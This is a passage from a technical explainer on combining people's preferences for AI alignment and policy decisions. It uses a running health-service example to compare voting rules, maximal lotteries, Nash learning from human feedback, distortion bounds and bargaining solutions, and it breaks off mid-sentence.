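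Many participants answered up to 100 comparisons, and Noothigattu and colleagues report that the models predicted roughly 90% of choices. According to *WeBuildAI*, participants felt confident that the models represented their beliefs, and taking part in the design made the process fairer. These results suggest that the method can work in a small organisation whose members know the problem well, but they are weaker evidence for a public system, where most people would give far fewer answers and know less about the options.

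Freedman and colleagues combined people's judgments without a vote in their kidney-exchange system, which researchers often mention alongside virtual democracy. They fitted one score for each of eight simplified types of patient to all the respondents' answers. To break a tie between equally large sets of transplants, the exchange algorithm picks the set whose patients have the highest total score. In simulations, this raised the chances of a transplant for high-scoring types and lowered them for low-scoring ones.

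Noothigattu and colleagues consider the use of these scores the system's main limitation, because the scores predict choices, not benefits to society. This can affect which transplants the algorithm picks. The imaginary patients $a$, $b$ and $c$ from the first section have scores of 1.00, 0.57 and 0.40. Suppose one set of four transplants would treat one patient like $a$ and three like $c$, for a total of 2.20, and another would treat four like $b$, for a total of 2.28. The algorithm would pick the second set. If the respondents had held the same views but answered more consistently, with a $\beta$ twice as large, every score would be squared. The totals would then be 1.48 and 1.30, and the algorithm would pick the first set.

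Voting on the tied sets would avoid adding up scores. But the respondents compared individual patients, so the designer would still have to assume something about how people value a set of patients.

*What If I Don't Like Any Of The Choices?* (2020) makes a broader objection. It uses the algorithms that assign students to schools to argue that aggregating individual preferences isn't enough for democratic governance. In the health service, for instance, a vote among P, Q and R gives patients no way to propose a fourth plan or to change each other's minds. Designers can reply that people may deliberate before they train their models, but then the designers are relying on deliberation for part of what the vote was supposed to do.

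### What Arrow's theorem rules out

In 1951 Kenneth Arrow proved that with three or more options, no voting rule can meet all of these conditions:

- It turns every possible collection of individual rankings into one consistent ranking for the group.
- If everyone prefers one option to another, so does the group.
- The group's ranking of two options depends only on how people rank those two.
- No single person's preferences always prevail.

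The Borda count breaks the third condition. In the earlier example, 55% of people rank the plans P, R, Q and 45% rank them R, Q, P, so the Borda winner is R. If the planners withdraw Q, nobody's ranking of P and R changes, but P now wins by 55% to 45%.

Virtual democracy can have this problem because it keeps people's models separate. Noothigattu and colleagues prove that if all the votes come from one averaged model, removing losing options never changes the winner under Borda or Copeland. A system that makes many decisions over different sets of options is therefore somewhat more consistent if it averages the models.

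Arrow's theorem concerns rules that use only rankings. If the designer knew everyone's rewards on a common scale, adding them up would meet the corresponding conditions, since the totals for two options don't depend on any third. When intensities are unknown, the designer can't do this, but can still give up one of the conditions or rely on people's disagreements having a simple structure. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* points out that classical guarantees are usually worst-case and ignore how real data are distributed. Arrow's theorem likewise shows that every rule fails for some collection of rankings, not that failures are common.

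The health example has such a simple structure because it has only two features and their weights sum to 1. For any two plans, everyone whose life-years weight is above some threshold prefers one plan, and everyone below it prefers the other. The person with the median weight is always in the majority, so majority votes can't contradict each other. The median weight is 0.5, so majority voting picks R, as taking the median weight did.

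### Majority cycles and maximal lotteries

With three features, majority votes can contradict each other. Suppose plan X scores 10 on life-years, plan Y scores 10 on priority for long waits, and plan Z scores 10 on access for poorer patients. Each plan scores 0 on the other two features. Three people have these weights, with the features in the same order:

| Person | Weights | Reward for X | Reward for Y | Reward for Z |
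|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| Ben | (0.2, 0.5, 0.3) | 2 | 5 | 3 |
| Carla | (0.3, 0.2, 0.5) | 3 | 2 | 5 |

Ana and Carla prefer X to Y, Ana and Ben prefer Y to Z, and Ben and Carla prefer Z to X. Each person's ranking is consistent, but the majority preferences form a cycle. Whichever plan the service picks, two of the three people prefer the same alternative.

A maximal lottery deals with this by choosing at random, with probabilities that no other option or lottery can beat on average. Let the margin between two options be the share of people who prefer the first minus the share who prefer the second. Here, X beats Y, Y beats Z and Z beats X, each by a margin of ⅓. If the lottery picks the plans with probabilities $p_X$, $p_Y$ and $p_Z$, its average margin against X is

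$$\tfrac13\,p_Z - \tfrac13\,p_Y$$

This must not be negative, so $p_Z$ must be at least $p_Y$. By the same reasoning, $p_X$ must be at least $p_Z$, and $p_Y$ must be at least $p_X$. All three probabilities must therefore be ⅓.

In a cycle of three, the maximal lottery gives each option a probability proportional to the margin between the other two. Suppose 40% of a larger population share Ana's ranking, 35% share Ben's and 25% share Carla's. X then beats Y by 0.30, Y beats Z by 0.50 and Z beats X by 0.20, so the lottery picks X 50% of the time, Y 20% and Z 30%. The Borda count would always pick Y, although 65% of people prefer X to Y.

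Halpern and colleagues credit the idea to Germain Kreweras and its systematic development to Peter Fishburn. They note that adding exact copies of an option doesn't affect the lottery, but adding near-copies can, no matter how similar they are. If there is a clear Condorcet winner, the lottery always picks it, so in the original health example it always picks R.

A maximal lottery therefore always picks the majority's favourite, even if only 51% of people share it. Choosing one person at random to decide would let the others prevail 49% of the time. Some people will also object to choosing a health plan by chance. The objection is weaker for a chatbot that answers the same question many times, because each answer's probability then becomes the share of users who get it.

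### Nash learning from human feedback

Munos and colleagues proposed Nash learning from human feedback, which applies this idea to language models. Developers train a preference model to predict what share of people would prefer one response to a prompt over another. Because the model predicts each comparison directly instead of giving every response its own score, it can represent a majority cycle.

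Developers then set up a game between two language models, in which each earns points when people would prefer its response to the other's. They look for an equilibrium, a way of responding that wins at least half the time on average against any other. With one prompt, a limited set of possible responses and no further constraints, the equilibrium is a maximal lottery. In practice, there are too many possible responses to list, so developers approach the equilibrium by training the model against opponents generated from its own successive versions. They also add a penalty that keeps the model close to its original version.

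### How much average reward a vote can lose

Votes ignore how strong preferences are, so the winner can have a lower average reward than another option. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, work out how large this loss can be. They measure it by distortion, the worst-case ratio of the highest average reward any option achieves to the average reward of the method's choice. A distortion of 1 means no loss, and a distortion of 2 means the method may achieve only half the highest possible average reward.

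In their model, everyone's rewards lie between 0 and 1, and people choose by the Bradley–Terry formula with the same $\beta$. With unlimited people giving one comparison each, no rule can guarantee a distortion below

$$D(\beta) = \frac{\beta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\beta}}{1-e^{-\beta}}$$

For large $\beta$, this is about half of $\beta$. Maximal lotteries achieve exactly this bound. The Borda count, and therefore standard reward training without a penalty for diverging from the original model, has a distortion of at most $D(\beta)^2$. For large $\beta$, its distortion is at least about $\beta$, so it grows between linearly and quadratically.

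| $\beta$ | Chance of choosing a reward of 1 over a reward of 0 | Distortion of maximal lotteries | Upper bound for Borda |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 2 | 88% | 1.31 | 1.72 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.00 | 25.00 |

The guarantees get worse as people answer more consistently, because their mistakes are the only evidence of how strongly they feel. If people never make mistakes, the distortion of any rule can grow with the number of options, and Borda's is infinite.

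The lower bound comes from a population whose answers don't reveal the best option. With $\beta$ = 10, suppose 4.8% of people give one special option a reward of 1 and every other option 0. The rest give the special option 0 and every other option 0.01. Every comparison then splits 50–50, because the many weak preferences offset the few strong ones. The special option has an average reward of about 0.048 and the others about 0.0095. No rule can identify the special option from these comparisons, so when there are many options, any rule will almost certainly choose one with about a fifth of the special option's average reward.

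To prove that maximal lotteries do no worse, Gölz and colleagues bound the logistic curve with straight lines. If $\bar r$ is the average reward across people, then

$$P(x \succ y) - \tfrac12 \le \beta\left(\tfrac14\,\bar r(x) - \ell\,\bar r(y)\right), \qquad \ell = \frac{\sigma(\beta)-\frac12}{\beta}$$

Let $x$ be the maximal lottery and $y$ the option with the highest average reward. The lottery wins at least half the time, so the left-hand side isn't negative, and $\bar r(y)/\bar r(x)$ is at most $1/(4\ell)$, which equals $D(\beta)$. The Borda bound has a square because its proof uses straight-line bounds twice. The proof does this because a Borda score compares each option with a random option and not directly with the best one.

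In the health example, choosing R instead of P loses a factor of just 1.07, much less than in the worst case. Dividing the example's rewards by 10 puts them between 0 and 1 and turns a $\beta$ of 1 into a $\beta$ of 10, for which the guarantee is only 5. With noisy answers, the maximal lottery picks P and loses nothing.

The bounds assume that everyone's rewards share a scale from 0 to 1 and that everyone has the same $\beta$. Comparisons can't confirm either assumption, and they can't identify the zero point, which the ratio depends on. An average of 0.2 is twice an average of 0.1, but if everyone's rewards were 0.5 higher, the ratio would be only 1.17. With several linked answers per person, a more elaborate rule might do better than the bound. The bound still holds for any rule that, when an option loses every head-to-head vote, picks it no more often than chance would.

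Standard training can do much worse when the trained model has to stay close to the original language model. Suppose the original model almost always gives one of two responses, but most comparisons involve a third that it almost never gives. The reward model fits those comparisons well at the expense of the two common responses, and may rank those two in the wrong order. Since the trained model is mostly limited to the common responses, training can then favor the one with a far lower average reward. Gölz and colleagues prove that this loss can grow exponentially with $\beta$, while Nash learning keeps the guarantee of $D(\beta)$ relative to the best model within the same limit. They leave open how badly standard training can do when the compared responses come from the original model.

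Even the optimal guarantee applies only to the population as a whole. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, extend it to every group on a list fixed in advance, including overlapping groups, by giving different users different lotteries. They tested their method on 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees, using the ratings to simulate one comparison per person. In the worst-off of six groups, the average distortion was 1.08, against 1.28 for Nash learning. Choosing a coffee uniformly at random gave 1.12, so Nash learning, which gives everyone the same lottery, was worse for some groups than ignoring preferences. The method suits a chatbot that knows something about its users, but it can't help a health service that has to choose one plan for everybody.

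### Sharing many decisions in proportion

If a system makes many decisions, a minority can get its way in some of them. Chandak, Goel and Peters (2024), in *Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making*, study rules under which a group that makes up 20% of voters and always agrees should approve of at least 20% of decisions. Voters mark the options they approve of instead of ranking them.

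One such rule, the Method of Equal Shares, gives each voter the same budget of imaginary money. Every decision has the same price, which the supporters of the chosen option split equally. The rule picks the option that costs each supporter least. Suppose the health service has 100 patients and must choose P, Q or R in each of 20 districts. If each patient has a budget of 1, a decision costs 5. If patients approve only their favourite plan, group A can pay for P in nine districts, group B for Q in eight, and group C for R in three. If the health service instead picked the plan with the most approvals, every district would get P.

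However, each group would be better off with R in every district. If every patient cares about all 20 districts equally, the proportional result gives A, B and C average rewards of 5.33, 4.81 and 5.04, while R gives them 5.5, 5.05 and 5.25. If everyone had also approved R, the rule would have chosen it every time. The designer's choice of how good a plan must be for a model to approve it can therefore matter more than the voting rule.

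The rules that Chandak and colleagues study need different amounts of information. Sequential Phragmén doesn't require the number of decisions in advance, but its guarantee is weaker, because a decision counts in a group's favour if even one member approves of it. The Method of Equal Shares does require that number. Proportional Approval Voting picks the sequence of decisions with the highest total score. A voter's first approved decision adds 1 to the score, the second ½ and the third ⅓. This rule gives the strongest guarantee, which extends to groups that agree only some of the time, but it requires all the options and votes in advance. Elkind and colleagues later proved that no rule can give this strongest guarantee if it must decide each case before the later ones are available.

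In an experiment first reported in 2023, Chandak and colleagues applied these rules to the Moral Machine data. They trained one model for each of 197 countries and let each model approve its favourite of 100 options in each of 100 decisions. They also trained a combined model on an equal number of answers from every country. The combined model matched simple approval voting, which picks the option with the most approvals, in 84% of decisions. The proportional rules spread satisfaction much more evenly and left the least satisfied quarter of countries better off.

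The experiment supports the criticism that a single model favours majorities even when its training data are balanced. But the team chose options on which countries disagreed, because ordinary cases produced very similar preferences. Each country also had one vote regardless of its population, and the models did not account for disagreement within countries.

Chandak and colleagues tested voting rules on real ballots, without learned models. They reran the 2022 elections in 14 Colorado counties and one Californian county, treating all the contests on a ballot as one sequence of decisions. Proportional Approval Voting distributed satisfaction more equally than the existing method, with almost no loss in average satisfaction.

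Dividing decisions among groups is harder to defend when the decisions concern individual patients. If group A's priorities decide one case and group B's the next, two patients with the same medical needs and waiting time can get different treatment because of the order of their cases. Flanigan and Si's work on inseparable priorities suggests that many respondents would object to this, even if each group got its fair share of decisions.

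## Bargaining between value systems

Adding up rewards requires a common scale for everyone's preferences, and voting avoids the need for one by ignoring how strongly people feel. Bargaining theory keeps some information about the strength of preferences without a common scale, because it compares each party's gain from an agreement only with that party's other possible gains.

### The Nash solution

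A bargaining problem consists of a feasible set and a disagreement point. The feasible set contains every combination of rewards that the parties could reach together. In the health example, plan P gives groups A, B and C rewards of 10, 1 and 5, plan Q gives them 0, 9 and 5, and plan R gives them 5.5, 5.05 and 5.25. The theory also allows lotteries between plans, so every weighted average of these combinations is feasible. The disagreement point is the outcome if the parties reach no agreement. Suppose for now that patients would then get no life-years and no priority for long waits. Every group gives that outcome a reward of 0.

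In 1950 the mathematician John Nash proposed choosing the outcome that maximises the product of the parties' gains over the disagreement point. When groups differ in size, each gain gets an exponent equal to the group's share of the population:

$$N(x) = \prod_i \big(r_i(x) - d_i\big)^{a_i}$$

Here $r_i(x)$ is group $i$'s reward for option $x$, $d_i$ is its reward at the disagreement point, and $a_i$ is its share. For R, the Nash product is $5.5^{0.45} \times 5.05^{0.40} \times 5.25^{0.15}$, or 5.28. P scores 3.59, and Q scores 0 because group A gains nothing from it, so R wins. The best lottery, which picks R 93% of the time and P 7% of the time, raises the product only to 5.29.

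Doubling group B's rewards made Q win under averaging. Under the Nash solution, the same doubling multiplies every plan's product by $2^{0.4}$, or about 1.32, so R still wins, with 6.96 against 4.73 for P. It therefore doesn't matter if one group's fitted weights are larger only because its members answered more carefully. Adding a constant to a group's rewards changes nothing either, because the rule uses only gains. The designer still has to fit each group's rewards separately, which is generally impossible with anonymous comparisons.

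Nash derived the rule for equal parties from four axioms, which Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025), in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, set out as follows:

- Scale invariance: rescaling a party's rewards doesn't change the solution.
- Pareto optimality: no feasible outcome is better for one party and at least as good for all the others.
- Symmetry: parties in identical positions get the same reward.
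- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: removing an outcome that the parties wouldn't have chosen doesn't change the solution.

For two parties, the derivation starts by rescaling the rewards so that each party gains exactly 1 from the outcome with the largest product of gains. No feasible outcome can have gains that add up to more than 2, because a lottery that gave it a small probability, and the first outcome the rest, would have a product above 1. The feasible set therefore fits inside the triangle of all gains that add up to 2 or less. If the whole triangle were feasible, the parties would be in identical positions, so symmetry and Pareto optimality would require a gain of 1 each. That outcome is in the original feasible set, so by the last axiom, removing the infeasible outcomes from the triangle does not change the solution.

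The version with exponents gives up symmetry so that larger groups can count for more. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019) point out in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty* that the result doesn't depend on how the designer divides people with the same values into groups. If group A were split in half, the two exponents would add up to A's original exponent.

### The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution

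The last of Nash's axioms is the most disputed. Suppose two equally large groups choose among three plans, which give them gains of (10, 0), (0, 10) and (7.5, 7.5). The Nash solution is the third plan. The planners then improve the first plan so that it gives the second group 7 instead of 0. The Nash solution switches to the improved plan, because 10 × 7 is more than 7.5 × 7.5. The second group ends up with 7 instead of 7.5, although the only change was an improvement for that group.

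In 1975 Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky replaced the disputed axiom with a monotonicity axiom, which rules out such losses. Their solution gives each party the same fraction of its largest possible gain and makes that fraction as large as possible. A party's largest possible gain is the most it could get from any feasible outcome that leaves nobody worse off than the disagreement point. In the example, this is 10 for each group, both before and after the improvement. A lottery between the improved plan and the second plan now gives each group 7.69, so both benefit.

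With three or more parties, giving each exactly the same fraction of its largest possible gain can waste possible gains, so a common extension maximises the smallest fraction first. In the health example with a disagreement point of 0, R gives A 55% of its largest possible gain, B 56% and C 100%. P gives B only 11%, and Q gives A nothing, so the method selects R again. If lotteries are allowed, the best one selects P with a 1% chance and R otherwise.

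The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution satisfies monotonicity but lets unchosen options affect the result. If the planners withdraw P, group A's largest possible gain falls from 10 to 5.5. R now gives A that maximum, so the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution shifts towards B and picks Q 31% of the time. The Nash solution picks R for certain. It is debatable whether A's claim should shrink because P is unavailable, but a designer who expects frequent changes to the list of options has a reason to prefer Nash. The standard Kalai–Smorodinsky solution also ignores group sizes.

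### Changing only the disagreement point

Both solutions depend on what happens if the parties fail to agree. In the next table, everyone's rewards and the three plans stay fixed, and the groups can agree on a single plan.

| What happens without an agreement | A's reward | B's reward | C's reward | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No life-years and no priority for long waits | 0 | 0 | 0 | R |
| P continues | 10 | 1 | 5 | P |
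| Q continues | 0 | 9 | 5 | Q |
| A randomly chosen person's group picks its favourite | 5.33 | 4.81 | 5.04 | R |

If P is the status quo, group A blocks any change because it would be worse off, and if Q is the status quo, group B blocks any change. If the fallback is instead a random group's favourite, with each group's chance equal to its share of the population, R makes everyone slightly better off.

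Small changes to the fallback can also change the Nash solution. Suppose the fallback is a weighted coin toss between P and Q. All three groups prefer R to the toss only if the chance of P is between about 49% and 55%. If it is 60%, group A prefers the toss to R, and the Nash solution is a lottery with an 84% chance of R and a 16% chance of P.

A party that fears a breakdown has little bargaining power. Suppose 99% of people give plan X a reward of 10 and plan Y a reward of 9, while the other 1% give X a reward of 0 and Y a reward of 10. If talks failed, the majority would get −1,000 and the minority −1. The Nash solution is Y, because choosing Y over X barely reduces the majority's gain over a breakdown, from 1,010 to 1,009, but raises the minority's from 1 to 11. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt derive the general condition for such results and count them as a limit on how well bargaining protects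 a large majority from a small minority.

The main objection to bargaining as a way of combining values is that the designer has to choose a starting point, and that choice can determine the result. Scale invariance removes the need to compare the sizes of different people's rewards, but it doesn't remove the need for this choice.

One reply is that real agreements depend on the same thing. In contractualist theories, an action is moral if reasonable people would agree to it. Le Pargneux and Cushman, in *Moral Judgment Is Sensitive to Bargaining Power*, point out that what people would agree to often depends on their alternatives, and that a party with more bargaining power can usually get a better deal. This supports using the real status quo if the aim is to predict or reach an agreement. It doesn't show that the status quo is fair, and a group that benefits from an unjust status quo could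 use it to block reform.

### Bargaining between moral theories

The objection is even harder to answer when the parties are moral theories. In 2009 the philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested that someone who is unsure which theory is right could imagine a moral parliament. Each theory gets delegates in proportion to the person's credence in it, and the delegates negotiate and vote. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt make the negotiation precise by treating the theories as parties to a Nash bargain, with the credences as exponents in the Nash product.

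The main alternative to bargaining is to average the theories' scores, weighted by credence, but then a very unlikely theory can determine the choice. Kaczmarek and colleagues imagine a donor who is confident that a malaria charity will save a child's life. The donor also gives a tiny credence to a religion on which another charity saves souls, each worth astronomically more than a life. The average favours the second charity if the value of a soul is large enough. Multiplying all the religion's values by a trillion would not change the outcome of a Nash bargain.

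But theories cannot walk away from a negotiation, so no fact settles what would happen without an agreement. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt consider three kinds of fallback:

- Each theory gets its lowest score among the available options.
- A theory chosen at random, with a probability equal to its credence, picks its favourite option.
- Something outside the bargain takes effect, such as doing nothing.

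The worst-case fallback changes if someone adds a terrible option that nobody wants. To prevent this, the designer can ignore any option that is worse than another option for some theory and no better for the rest. In the health example, the lowest remaining rewards are 0 for A, 1 for B and 5 for C, and R still wins.

Kaczmarek and colleagues add a proposal based on property rights, which treats each theory as an agent. Each theory owns a share of the person's resources equal to the person's credence in it, and spends that share as it likes unless the theories find a deal that benefits them all. If one theory favours deworming pills and the other soup kitchens, there is nothing to trade, so the donor splits the money. If one favours more births and the other fewer, spending half the money on fertility treatment and half on contraception achieves nothing by either theory's standards. If malaria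 nets have some value under both theories, they agree to spend all the money on nets instead.

When a choice can't be divided, each theory gets a chance of deciding it. This can produce a good compromise, but it can also leave the decision to a lottery. For example, someone with 10% credence that they should push a man in front of a trolley to save two others would have a 10% chance of doing it. Kaczmarek and colleagues disagree among themselves about whether that is plausible. Their alternative is to take the action with the highest probability, which here is not pushing him.

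The choice of fallback seems to matter in practice. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, built a Moral Parliament Tool for dividing a budget between projects, and its *Metanormative Methods* surveys the voting and bargaining methods behind the tool. A researcher who worked on the Nash version had the informal impression that its results were very sensitive to the fallback, and that true bargains were rare under plausible fallbacks. If the fallback let each worldview spend its own share of the budget, the worldviews usually had projects that suited them so well that no compromise was better for all of them. If that is right, the property-rights proposal may often do little more than split the money.

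A defender of bargaining can also say that every rule based on strength of preference needs a similar choice. Averaging needs a unit for comparing people, and normalisation needs a set of options over which to measure the range. A disagreement point is at least an outcome the stakeholders can discuss. For the health service, the favourite of a randomly chosen group seems the fairest of these fallbacks, because it gives larger groups more influence without favouring whoever likes the existing plan. But the designer chooses it for moral reasons, and the comparison data don't support it over the others.

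### One large bargain or many small ones

The result of a Nash bargain can also depend on how many decisions it covers. In an example from Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, Jenny must either kill one person or let two die, and must also give money either to reduce extinction risk or to support homeless people. She has equal credence in two theories, which score the combinations as follows.

| Combination | Utilitarian theory | Common-sense theory |
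|---|---|---|
| Kill one, reduce extinction risk | 10 | −10 |
| Let two die, reduce extinction risk | 9 | 9 |
| Kill one, support homeless people | −9 | −9 |
| Let two die, support homeless people | −10 | 10 |

If the theories bargain over both decisions together, with the worst-case fallback, the outcome is to let two die and reduce extinction risk. Each theory concedes the decision that has lower stakes by its own measure. If they bargain over each decision separately, they can't trade concessions, and the Nash solution is to toss a fair coin for each decision. Each theory's expected score is then 0 instead of 9.

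Averaging the scores avoids this problem if each theory's scores for one decision don't depend on the other decision. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt consider the problem a serious defect of bargaining, because nobody can bargain over all their future decisions at once, and any smaller set seems arbitrary. Kaczmarek and colleagues reply that the bargain should cover whatever plans a person can decide on now. Jenny can decide on both actions together, so her bargain should cover both. On this view, the designers of an AI system should let the parties bargain over its whole policy before deployment, since a policy specifies what the system will do in many situations.

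In 2019, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively concluded that bargaining was worse than at least one way of averaging normalised scores. Their published version, *A Bargaining-Theoretic Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (2024), leaves open which approach is better.

### Averaging before or after the bargain

A designer usually has a posterior over each group's weights and can average over this uncertainty before or after combining the groups' rewards. The order makes no difference if the designer sums the rewards, but it can change which option scores highest under the Nash product.

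Suppose only P and R are available, the disagreement point is 0, and there are two groups of equal size. The first group has weights (1, 0), so its rewards are 10 for P and 5.5 for R. The designer thinks the second group's weights are equally likely to be (1, 0) or (0, 1).

| | P | R |
|---|---|---|
| Second group's reward with weights (1, 0) | 10 | 5.5 |
| Second group's reward with weights (0, 1) | 0 | 5 |
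| Second group's expected reward | 5 | 5.25 |
| Nash product of the expected rewards | 7.07 | 5.37 |
| Average of the two possible Nash products | 5.00 | 5.37 |
| Expected sum of both groups' rewards | 15 | 10.75 |

P wins if the designer averages the rewards before multiplying them, but R wins if the designer multiplies first and then averages, because P has a 50% chance of giving the second group nothing. Averaging first suits a designer who thinks the second group would accept that gamble, while multiplying first suits one who wants to avoid leaving a group with nothing.

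Because it averages first, the Nash product also treats a lottery as equivalent to a sure outcome with the same expected rewards. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt object to this with the example of a donor torn between fighting poverty and helping animals. If each theory values every extra pound as much as the last, a Nash bargain ranks splitting the money and tossing a suitably weighted coin for all of it equally. They doubt that people who want to split their donations would be just as happy with the coin.

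Both orders assume that the second group's rewards have the same scale whichever weights are correct. Averaging the logarithms of the Nash products removes this assumption, because doubling the rewards under one set of weights then adds the same amount to every plan's score. But the logarithm of 0 is minus infinity, so P would lose even if the weights (0, 1) had a one-in-a-million chance of being correct.

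### Voting with a limited budget

A system that makes many decisions could let moral theories concentrate their influence where they care most. Ecoffet and Lehman (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, tested this idea with a method called Nash voting. Its name comes from the Nash equilibrium, a situation in which no player can do better by changing strategy alone, and not from the Nash bargaining solution. It works as follows:

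1. Each theory gets the same budget of votes for an episode.
2. At every step, each theory votes for or against each available action, with votes of any size.
3. The system multiplies the votes by its credences in the theories and takes the action with the highest total.
4. Each theory pays for its votes. If it tries to spend more than it has left, the system shrinks its votes to fit.

Reinforcement learning trains each theory to spend its budget in whatever way brings it the most reward over the episode.

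Ecoffet and Lehman tried the method on simulated trolley problems with a utilitarian theory, which counts all harm, and a deontological theory, which counts only harm that the system causes. In the simplest problem, the theory with more credence always won, however many people were on the track. Both theories spent their whole budgets on the single decision, so their votes didn't reflect how much was at stake for each. When each episode contained two trolley problems, with an unknown number of people in the second, the theories sometimes saved votes, and the outcome began to depend on the stakes.

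Nash voting also failed to find compromises. In one problem, the system could push a large man onto the track, divert the trolley towards two people, or do nothing and let it hit a larger number, $X$. The utilitarian theory scored these actions −1, −2 and −$X$, and the deontological theory scored them −4, −1 and 0. Diverting the trolley is a reasonable compromise, but apart from a few training artefacts, the system always chose the action ranked highest under whichever theory had more credence. A Nash bargain with the worst-case fallback would divert the trolley whenever $X$ is above 2, because each of the other actions leaves one theory with no gain over that fallback.

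Training was also often unstable. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, gives a general reason why several learners are hard to train together. Standard methods for a single learner assume that its environment follows fixed rules, which isn't true when the other parties are learning too.

Ecoffet and Lehman's alternative, variance voting, requires each theory to vote according to its true preferences, normalised by their variance. It chose to divert the trolley when the credences in the two theories were similar, but adding a "doomsday" action that neither theory wanted often changed that choice to doing nothing. The new action increased the utilitarian theory's variance much more than the other theory's, which weakened its votes on the other actions. Nash voting did not have this problem. The experiments used small grid worlds with invented scores, so they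 illustrate how the methods can fail but not how often they would fail in realistic settings.

### Comparing whole policies

A policy specifies what a system will do in every situation. Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia (2024), in *Policy Aggregation*, combine people's preferences over whole policies without a common scale or a disagreement point. They start with a separate reward function for each person and describe every policy by how often it would take each action in each situation. Together, these descriptions form a geometric shape. A person's ranking of a policy is the share of the shape's volume taken up by policies the person likes no more than that one.

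The health service's choice is a simple case in which the policies are lotteries over P, Q and R. Group A prefers R to 55% of all possible lotteries, B prefers it to 51%, and C prefers it to all the others. P is the best policy for A but the worst for B.

Alamdari and colleagues adapt several voting rules to these rankings, including approval voting and the Borda count. They also propose a max-quantile rule, which selects a policy whose lowest ranking from any person is as high as possible. They find this policy by repeatedly guessing a percentage, checking whether some policy beats at least that share of policies for every person, and raising or lowering the guess accordingly. Some policy always beats at least 1/e, or about 37%, of the alternatives for everyone, regardless of how many people there are or how much they disagree, and no higher share can be guaranteed in general.

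The experiment simulated an inspector who could visit one of five warehouses at a time to prevent accidents. In one version, five people each cared about a different warehouse, and the penalties for accidents were on very different scales. The team rescaled each person's results to run from 0 to 1 and measured inequality with the Gini index, which is 0 when everyone does equally well. "Nash welfare" is the unweighted geometric mean of the rescaled results.

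| Rule | Gini index | Nash welfare |
|---|---|---|
| Highest total reward | 0.439 | 0.050 |
| Highest reward for the worst-off person | 0.286 | 0.221 |
| Borda count | 0.023 | 0.536 |
| Max-quantile | 0.019 | 0.536 |

With ten people who cared about random sets of warehouses, max-quantile again had the lowest inequality, but the Borda count had slightly higher Nash welfare (0.680 against 0.647).

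The comparison is weaker than it looks, because the team applied the total-reward and worst-off rules to the original rewards, whose scales did not match. It shows that ignoring scale can be very unfair, but not that voting beats a sum of normalised rewards. The team also did not test a Nash bargain. They group Nash welfare with the rules that are sensitive to rescaling, which is correct if the designer multiplies raw rewards, since adding a constant can then change the winner. Measuring gains from a fixed outcome instead solves that problem.

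The volumes also depend on how the designer describes the available actions. If the service listed Q twice under different names, a random policy would choose Q more often, and every group's rankings could change. The set of possible policies therefore plays much the same role as a disagreement point, and it also depends on the designer's choices.

### What people consider a good compromise

In *Intuitions of Compromise* (2024), Moore, Choi and Levine tested whether people's judgments are closer to the sum or the Nash product. They asked adults in the United States to imagine that a local health department wanted feedback on three proposals, and to choose the "best compromise". Each proposal would help three groups of equal size by different amounts, for example by shortening the wait for an appointment or adding years of life.

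In one scenario, the first proposal saved the three groups $51, $1 and $1 on a medical visit, the second saved them $1, $101 and $101, and the third saved them $51 each. The second has the highest sum, and the third has the highest Nash product. Some participants saw only numbers. Others also saw a bar chart whose area represented the sum, a three-dimensional chart whose volume represented the product, or both. Each condition had 102 participants.

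| Condition | Chose the Nash option when the rules disagreed | Chose the sum's option when the rules disagreed | Chose the shared option when the rules agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers only | 54% | 17% | 42% |
| Area chart | 76% | 12% | 73% |
| Volume chart | 67% | 18% | 64% |
| Both charts | 73% | 11% | 76% |

Guessing would give 33% in every cell. Participants preferred the Nash option in all four conditions, even the one with the chart designed to represent the sum. However, these scenarios used only the values 1, 51 and 101, so a proposal often gave a group almost nothing or a lot. Participants may have avoided proposals that left somebody with almost nothing. The low agreement in the numbers-only condition also suggests that many participants weren't calculating anything like a product.

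Moore and colleagues found the same preference with values drawn from the whole range between 1 and 101. They also compared the Nash product with a sum that subtracts a penalty for inequality. Participants preferred the Nash option at every penalty size where the two rules disagreed. The rules never disagreed at the other two penalty sizes, so the experiment doesn't show whether people multiply gains or add them up and subtract a penalty of about that size.

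The team gave the same scenarios to language models, replacing the charts with written instructions for calculating the sum or the product. GPT-4 preferred the Nash option even more strongly than people did. But in the scenarios with three values, when both rules favored the same option, GPT-4 chose it more often than chance only if it had received the instructions for the product alone. It did better with the wider range of values. Claude 3 behaved similarly, and smaller models were closer to chance. GPT-4 had apparently learned some preference for compromise but didn't apply either rule reliably. The tests don't show how current models would behave.

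The two rules rarely disagreed in existing datasets. They recommended different choices in 1,521 of 98,694 cases (1.5%) from a collection of everyday moral dilemmas, and in 89 of 12,600 (0.7%) from the Moral Machine. They disagreed in 17% of randomly generated scenarios. Moore and colleagues call these figures rough, because they depend heavily on how the numbers are set up.

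## Protecting the worst-off group or keeping several reward models

Any single compromise can leave some group with an outcome it strongly dislikes. A designer who wants to avoid this can choose the option that is best for whichever group fares worst, a rule called maximin. Alternatively, the designer can keep several reward functions instead of combining them.

### Maximin in the health example

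Maximin picks plan R because its worst-off group gets a reward of 5.05, compared with 1 under P and 0 under Q. A lottery that chooses R 95% of the time and Q 5% of the time does slightly better, giving each of the three groups an expected reward of about 5.24.

The group sizes don't matter. Group C's preferences don't matter either. Its weights are a mixture of A's and B's, so its reward always falls between theirs.

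Many rules lie between averaging and maximin. Xiong and Singh (2025), in *Projection Optimization*, study a family that scores an option by

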